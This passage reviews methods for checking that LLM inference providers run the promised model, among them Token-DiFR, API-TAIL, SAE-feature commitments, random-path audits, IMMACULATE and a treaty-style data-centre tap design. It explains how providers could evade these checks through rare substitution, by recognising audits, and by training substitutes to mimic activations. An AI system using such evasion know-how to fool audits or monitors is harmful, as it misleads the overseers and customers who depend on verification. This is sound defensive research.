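Sampling at temperature zero involves no random noise and needs no seed, so customers can already use Token-DiFR on services that host open-weight models. Karvonen and colleagues tested five hosts of Llama-3.1-8B this way, with 2,000 prompts each. Groq's answers were close to those of the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's resembled those of an 8-bit version, which is what it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template, which probably explains much of their difference. A high score therefore shows that something differs from the specification,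 but not that the provider uses cheaper weights. A low score at temperature zero can also mislead, because a dishonest provider could run M for those requests and M' for all others.

### Which set-ups count as honest

All of these methods need a threshold, which depends on which differences the verifier accepts as honest. Karvonen and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on both vLLM and Hugging Face's software library, with the same weights at the same precision. The Hugging Face version averaged a Token-DiFR score of 0.06 when they checked it against vLLM. The 4-bit version averaged 0.05.

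A verifier that accepts both programs can't use this average to detect 4-bit weights. The verifier's sampling rules still provided some evidence, because they excluded 1.1% of the 4-bit version's tokens and only 0.2% of the Hugging Face version's. Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face runs out of their main definition of honest service, and the figures in the table above depend on that choice. They argue that the user has to decide whether such a difference is acceptable. Small changes were much easier to detect when the provider and verifier used the same GPUs and software.

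Defining legitimate set-ups too narrowly leads to false accusations. When Mei and colleagues took penalties for repeated words off API-TAIL's list, API-TAIL flagged the Qwen developer's own service in 26.9% of audits of short answers. Even with the full list, a service that openly adds its own system prompt failed 79% of these audits. An auditor and provider should therefore agree on the permitted hardware, software and settings before testing, or they may end up disputing what the provider promised.

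TOPLOC, API-TAIL and both DiFR methods also require M's weights. The developer of a closed model can still use these methods to check its own servers for bugs, but customers would have to trust the result.

### Rare substitution

A provider can also avoid detection by using M' only occasionally. If a 4-bit copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B produces one answer in ten, the average Token-DiFR score rises by about 0.005, which is less than the 0.02 difference between the honest averages on two types of GPU. More text makes the average more precise, but this doesn't help if the verifier has to accept both GPUs.

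Using only the largest scores can work better than averaging all of them. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a bug that picked one of the top two tokens at random 1% of the time. The ordinary average did not detect the bug for Qwen3-30B-A3B. When they kept only the most extreme 0.01% of scores and set the rest to zero, 10,000 tokens were enough for an AUC of 1.

A verifier can also judge each answer separately and count the failures, as API-TAIL does. Suppose a test wrongly flags 1% of honest answers and catches every substitute. In 1,000 answers, an honest provider would get about 10 flags, give or take 3. A provider that substitutes 1% of the answers would get about 20, which stands out. One that substitutes a single answer in the thousand would get about 11, which is within the normal variation for an honest provider.

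To catch a provider that substitutes a single answer, a test must be reliable enough to judge that answer alone. Activation fingerprints come close when the substitute is a 4-bit copy, since they need only a few tokens to detect it. But they don't show who wrote the text, and the verifier has to re-run the substituted answer.

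## Committing to a record first and auditing a random sample

Checking every answer costs too much for most services, so an auditor has to pick a few. If the provider knows which few, it can run M for those and M' for the rest. A commitment solves part of this problem, because the auditor can wait to choose until the provider has fixed the evidence. The exchange has four steps:

1. The provider answers the request and keeps a record of some of the numbers the model computed. Along with the answer, it sends a commitment to this record, usually the root of a Merkle tree.
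2. The verifier picks at random which parts of the record to inspect.
3. The provider opens those parts.
4. The verifier checks that the opened numbers match the commitment, then tests whether they could have come from M.

If the verifier picked first, the provider could compute only the chosen numbers with M and fill the rest of the record with anything.

The verifier also has to choose the random sample itself. Full proofs can derive their random numbers from a hash of the prover's own messages, because a false claim has almost no chance of passing on any attempt. But if a spot check that misses 5% of forgeries chose its sample this way, the provider could change an unimportant entry, hash the record again, and repeat until the hash selected only harmless entries. This would take about 20 attempts on average.

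### Why SVIP permits parallel serving

SVIP, the method that asks for a secret transformation of the model's activations, doesn't require the provider to send a commitment with its answer. Anchuri and colleagues explain that a trusted intermediary trains an extra task for each model and gives users the secrets. The intermediary must also replace the secrets regularly, since a provider could pose as a user and work them out. But even if the secrets never leak, they don't protect against parallel serving, because the provider can still run M when the question arrives.

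All 11 substitutes that passed Liu's SVIP-style check failed under a protocol in which the provider commits first. However, the provider had different options in each case. It could run M after the question came under the SVIP-style check, but it committed to a record of M' under the new protocol. A provider that ran M for every answer would have passed both, so committing earlier only increases the computation needed to cheat.

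### A record made of sparse-autoencoder features

Liu's protocol, published in April 2026, records "features" that a sparse autoencoder computes from the model's activations. The autoencoder is a small, separate network that turns the activations into a much longer list of features, nearly all of which are zero for any given token. Activations are hard to interpret because each one usually takes part in many different patterns, but researchers have linked many features to something recognisable, such as a topic or a grammatical role. For the model Gemma-2-9B, Liu used a public autoencoder that turns 3,584 activations into 131,072 features, of which about 114 are active at a time.

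For each token position $t$, the provider keeps the 32 most active features and their values, and hashes them into one leaf of a Merkle tree:

$$\text{leaf}_t = H(\text{meta} \,\|\, t \,\|\, \text{top32}_t)$$

The "meta" part contains the model's name, the autoencoder and layer, a nonce, the provider's public key, and hashes of the prompt and the answer. The provider sends the root with the answer. The verifier then picks random positions, and the provider opens the features at those positions.

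To score them, the verifier uses a public library of 96 reference prompts from research on how models perform particular tasks, such as working out whom a pronoun refers to. Liu ran M on each prompt under several hardware and software settings. For the 32 strongest features, Liu noted the average value $\mu$ and the typical variation $\sigma$. The score for reference prompt $i$ is

$$z_i = \frac{1}{32}\sum_{j} \frac{|f_j - \mu_{ij}|}{\sigma_{ij}}$$

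where $f_j$ is the opened value of feature $j$, or zero if the record doesn't contain it. Suppose M usually gives a feature the value 5, with a variation of 0.5. An opened value of 5.4 adds 0.8 to the sum, and a missing feature adds 10. The verifier averages the scores over the reference prompts and rejects the answer if the result is above a threshold, which was 1.509 for Qwen3-1.7B and 1.09 for two Gemma models.

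Liu reports that the protocol rejected all 17 attackers in the main count, across three claimed models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. A fuller table lists 33 attackers, also all rejected. For Qwen3-1.7B, substitutes from other model families scored between 52 and 81. Making the commitment lengthened a forward pass by at most 2.1% when the server handled 32 requests together, and 18.5% when it handled one.

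### How far the result carries

The attack that came closest to succeeding on Qwen3-1.7B suggests that a determined provider might evade detection. Liu trained a smaller Qwen model to imitate M's activations on the reference prompts, which lowered the smaller model's score from 57 to 4.19. The training took 24 minutes on one GPU and cost about 32 cents. It also made the smaller model worse at predicting text, raising its perplexity by 55%. A larger adapter and a version with direct access to the scoring rule did no better. But Liu excludes full retraining of the substitute, which a company that stood to save real money could easily afford. None of the attacks used a quantised copy of M, which is the hardest substitute to detect with other methods.

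The threshold is also less certain than a count of zero false alarms suggests. Liu first set it at 1.13, based on 64 honest runs of Qwen3-1.7B. Of 48 more honest runs with other random seeds, 24 scored above 1.13. Liu then raised the threshold to the highest score among all 112 runs, so none of them could exceed it.

The scoring rule has a more basic problem. Liu calculates that a provider who invents a record without running M can't score below 44.24, because the reference prompts involve 1,472 different features and a record has room for only 32 per position. But M's own record of an ordinary request has the same limit, so it couldn't score below 44.24 against the whole library either. Since the honest runs scored at most 1.509, Liu presumably got those scores by running the reference prompts and comparing each one with its own reference values.

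If that is right, the experiments show that the method can recognise M on 96 known prompts, but they don't show that it can judge an answer to a customer's question. A provider could then run M only for the reference prompts, which are public. Liu suggests rotating the prompts or keeping some secret, which would make them harder to spot.

The commitment also doesn't prove that the provider computed the features from the customer's request. Only the cost of running both models deters the provider from serving them in parallel. The work is a preprint by one author, who promises to release the code on publication.

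### What other designs open and trust

Three other designs also have the provider commit first, but they differ in what it opens and whom the verifier has to trust.

| Design | The provider commits to | The verifier gets | The verifier trusts | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu | 32 features per token | features at random positions | the reference library | up to 2.1% more time at 32 requests |
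| TensorCommitments, by Baser and colleagues | activations of every layer | entries from selected layers | whoever ran a one-time setup | 0.97% of inference time for the provider, 0.12% for the verifier |
| Random-path test, by Anchuri and colleagues | activations of every layer | activations and weights along a random path | the published commitment to M's weights | 5.8 ms to commit, 3.4 MB of proof, 12.44 ms to verify |
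| *IMMACULATE* | the scores behind each choice of token | a proof of how far those scores are from M's | the proof system, which is an Intel enclave in the prototype | up to 1% of throughput, plus the proofs |

To catch a provider that commits truthfully to what M' computed, each design needs some information about M from outside the record.

In TensorCommitments, the verifier uses M's weights to recompute the opened entries. The system replaces the hashes of a Merkle tree with polynomials. It arranges the activations in a multidimensional grid to make fitting the polynomials faster. Fitting a polynomial to 4,096 numbers took 4.1 seconds when they were arranged in a line and 0.125 seconds when they were arranged in a square. The polynomials require a setup in which someone generates secret numbers, publishes values derived from them, and deletes the originals. Anyone who kept the secret numbers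 could open a commitment to false values.

The verifier in this system ranks layers by how much they seem to matter for the output and is more likely to check the most important ones. This catches more attacks on those layers for the same effort, but a provider that knows the ranking can guess which layers the verifier will probably skip. Baser and colleagues state that the chance of accepting a wrong output depends on how the verifier distributes its checks across layers.

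### Following a random path through the network

Anchuri and colleagues' test doesn't require the verifier to have the weights. The developer publishes a commitment to M's weights in advance, and the provider opens the ones the verifier needs.

Suppose the verifier picks an output neuron with a recorded value of 10, whose inputs have recorded values of 3 and 4. The provider opens M's weights for these inputs, 2 and 1. Since 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, the check passes. The verifier then picks one of the two inputs at random, checks how the previous layer produced it, and repeats this until it reaches the prompt. A truthful record of M' fails these checks because its numbers don't follow from M's weights.

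The researchers first considered checking single neurons at random, but related models compute very similar numbers in their early layers. Between Llama-2-7B and its chat version, the average difference grew from 0.013 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last. A single check in an early layer would therefore often pass even if the provider had substituted a related model. A complete path always includes the late layers, and it ends at the prompt, which the provider can't change.

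For Llama-2-7B, the provider took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the activations, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to generate a full proof on the same computer. The audit proof is larger than zkLLM's, at about 3.4 megabytes compared with 183 kilobytes, and roughly half of it consists of the model's weights and their openings. Each audit therefore reveals part of the model, so the test in its current form is unsuitable for models with closed weights.

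The method is faster but gives a weaker guarantee. The formal argument covers a provider that runs another model and commits to that model's true activations. It assumes that models with clearly different outputs also have clearly different activations, which the researchers support with experiments on image classifiers and Llama-2-7B.

A provider can also forge the record. It could change a single number in a layer of 4,096 neurons and compute everything after that correctly. A random path has only a 1 in 4,096 chance of going through the altered neuron. For a 95% chance of finding it, the verifier would need about 12,300 paths, or 42 gigabytes of proof if no two paths shared any data. Anchuri and colleagues leave full protection for language models as an open problem.

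The experiments included some forgeries, such as searching for activations that would lead to a desired output. Across about 3.5 million paths in Llama-2-7B, the forged activations never came close to M's true activations. But the protocol doesn't measure that distance. It checks only whether each recorded number follows from the ones before it, so a record with one altered number can end up far from M's and still pass almost every check.

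### Proving a few answers with *IMMACULATE*

In *IMMACULATE*, the provider commits to the scores from which it picked each token. An auditor sends requests as an ordinary customer, then reveals its identity after receiving an answer and demands a proof. The proof runs M at full precision over the same tokens, compares M's scores with the committed ones, and reports the difference. It also confirms that the text the customer received follows from the committed scores.

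The large distances therefore expose a provider that truthfully commits to the scores of M'. If the provider commits to M's scores instead, the text from M' won't follow from them at every position. The proof also covers the number of tokens, so the provider can't bill for hidden reasoning that never took place.

The researchers measured the distance on a scale from 0, for identical probabilities, to 1, for no overlap. With Llama-3-70B, the distance exceeded 0.1 for 0.017% of tokens when the provider was honest, 1.7% when it used an 8-bit copy, and 11% when an 8-billion-parameter model answered. They then set a rule that they expect to flag fewer than one honest answer in 100,000, though they extrapolated this rate from only a few thousand answers. The rule caught between 1.3% and 10.3% of answers from 8-bit copies, and between 42% and 99% of answers from smaller models.

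The paper claims that its method works without trusted hardware, but the prototype generated its proofs in an Intel TDX enclave, which took 400 to 900 times as long as ordinary inference on a GPU. If the provider owns that machine, the physical attacks on TDX also apply to the proofs. A cryptographic proof could replace the enclave, but it would have to cover floating-point arithmetic, and methods for proving such arithmetic are still at an early stage.

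### How many audits are enough

Suppose a provider uses M' for a share $s$ of its answers, and the verifier audits $k$ answers at random. If every check is perfect, the provider escapes only if all $k$ answers came from M. Each one did with probability $1-s$, so the chance of catching the provider at least once is

$$P = 1 - (1-s)^k$$

With $s$ = 5% and $k$ = 60, the provider escapes detection with probability $0.95^{60}$, or 4.6%, so the verifier catches it about 95% of the time. The formula doesn't include the total number of answers, so 60 audits work as well for a service that produces a billion answers a day as for one that produces ten thousand.

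If a check catches a substituted answer only with probability $d$, then $s$ becomes $sd$:

$$P = 1 - (1-sd)^k$$

This table gives the number of audits needed for a 95% chance of catching the provider:

| Share of answers from M' | Perfect checks | Checks that catch 10% | Checks that catch 1.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 299 | 2,303 |
| 5% | 59 | 598 | 4,608 |
| 1% | 299 | 2,995 | 23,043 |

The last column uses the lowest detection rate in *IMMACULATE* for 8-bit copies. Even 23,000 audits are a tiny fraction of a large service's traffic, so a weak check can be good enough if it takes little compute and almost never flags an honest answer.

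The second condition is essential. If a check wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, 60 audits of an honest provider produce at least one false alarm 45% of the time, so the verifier can't act on a single flag. *IMMACULATE* suggests running 3,000 audits a day and rejecting the provider after four flags in one day. At the paper's estimated false-alarm rate, an honest provider would fail on fewer than one day in 10 million. If a provider substitutes 10% of its answers and each check has a 1% chance of catching a substituted answer, the provider has about a 35% chance of failing on any given day and about a 95% chance of failing at least once in a week.

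### Providers that recognise audits

The formulas assume that the provider treats audited answers like any others. If it recognises a share $r$ of the audits and runs M for them, the chance of catching it drops to

$$P = 1 - (1-s(1-r)d)^k$$

With perfect checks, $s$ = 5% and $k$ = 60, a provider that recognises 90% of the audits gets caught only 26% of the time. The verifier would need about 600 audits to get back to a 95% chance of catching it. If the provider recognises every audit, no number of them will catch it.

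*IMMACULATE* assumes that the provider never recognizes the auditor's requests before answering them. But the auditor reveals itself after every answer, so the provider learns which account it used and what its questions look like. An auditor that makes 3,000 requests a day would need a steady supply of new accounts and realistic questions.

A better option is to audit answers that real customers have already received, so that the provider has no auditor to recognise when it generates them. The provider must make a commitment with every answer and keep the records until the audit deadline. *IMMACULATE* estimates roughly 1 kilobyte per token, so a service that generates a billion tokens a day would store about a terabyte for each day of that period. The provider could still guess which customers never ask for an audit and substitute a different model only for them.

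A provider that ran both the promised model and another model for every answer would also pass these audits if the check doesn't test which model wrote the text. *IMMACULATE* excludes attacks that raise the provider's computing costs, on the assumption that the provider only wants to save money.

Anchuri and colleagues point out that penalties can make up for a low detection rate. If the chance of getting caught is 95%, a fine slightly larger than the provider's gain makes cheating unprofitable on average. If it's 26%, the fine has to be about four times the gain. This deters a company that routinely substitutes another model, but it does little to protect someone who depends on one particular answer. If a verifier audits one answer in a thousand, a single substituted answer escapes the audit 99.9% of the time.

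### Auditing a whole data centre

In all these designs, the provider writes its own record, so it can leave out anything that never reaches a customer who asks for commitments. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper by Cankaya, proposes separate devices that record everything entering or leaving a group of AI servers. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. The system is meant for an agreement between rival governments, such as the United States and China, that might allow only approved models to run. The prover is then a government and all its companies, and the verifier is a rival government that would like to steal the prover's secrets.

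The system works as follows:

1. Network taps on the servers' connection to the outside hash all the traffic. They have fixed functions and can't tell where one request ends and the next begins.
2. Only the hashes leave the building. The prover keeps the traffic and writes a manifest, which lists the requests that each series of hashes covers.
3. The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random.
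4. The prover enters the matching traffic into an isolated facility on its own site. Each side has its own computers there, which check the traffic against the hashes, reassemble the requests and run the declared model again.
5. The computers compare their results. If they agree, the facility releases a verdict in a format that both sides have accepted in advance.

The new run reproduces the recorded output only if the prover declared the right model and settings. Cankaya argues that the evidence can identify each forward pass and show when and on which hardware it ran. Different models sometimes produce the same tokens, so the verifier might also require hashes or short projections of the activations.

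This system can detect ordinary parallel serving, because text from M' has to leave through a tap and rerunning M wouldn't reproduce it. The design also addresses whether a company runs other models on the same hardware, which inference proofs can't show. The prover has to explain all the traffic that leaves the servers. To find work that produces little traffic, Cankaya adds checks of the servers' memory and an accounting of their computing resources.

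### What the taps require

This method depends on the servers communicating only through the taps. Guards or cameras have to record who enters the data centre and which devices they touch, and sensors have to detect suspicious radio signals and sound. Both sides need the right to inspect the cabling and optical parts, sometimes by taking them to a laboratory and destroying them. The isolated facility needs enough computing power from each side to run the largest models. The taps also can't record anything in a data centre the prover has kept secret.

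The exact comparison also requires repeatable computation, and Cankaya points to work on this such as Verde, by Arun and colleagues. Even the network traffic varies between runs, because operating systems divide the same data into different packets. The prover therefore has to store all the traffic or install special networking software.

In Cankaya's design, each side uses its own processors and can watch what the other's devices send. The only parts both sides must trust are simple optical ones, such as fused glass fibres that copy a signal and links that carry light in only one direction. The design avoids any chip that both would have to trust. Researchers in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades to build such chips and, according to Cankaya, have succeeded only with extremely simple ones.

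A prover that can't produce the traffic behind a hash has failed the audit. But if a new run gives a different output, the cause could be a false declaration or an innocent software fault or memory error. If the prover expects the verifier to excuse such differences as faults, it has less to fear from an audit, but treating every fault as cheating would soon wreck the agreement. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree on an investigation procedure beforehand but doesn't specify one.

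The paper aims for a system that costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, and that can be installed within weeks or months using parts already on the market. Cankaya describes the design as a working draft, asks experts to find its mistakes, and leaves open where the verifier's own equipment would be located.
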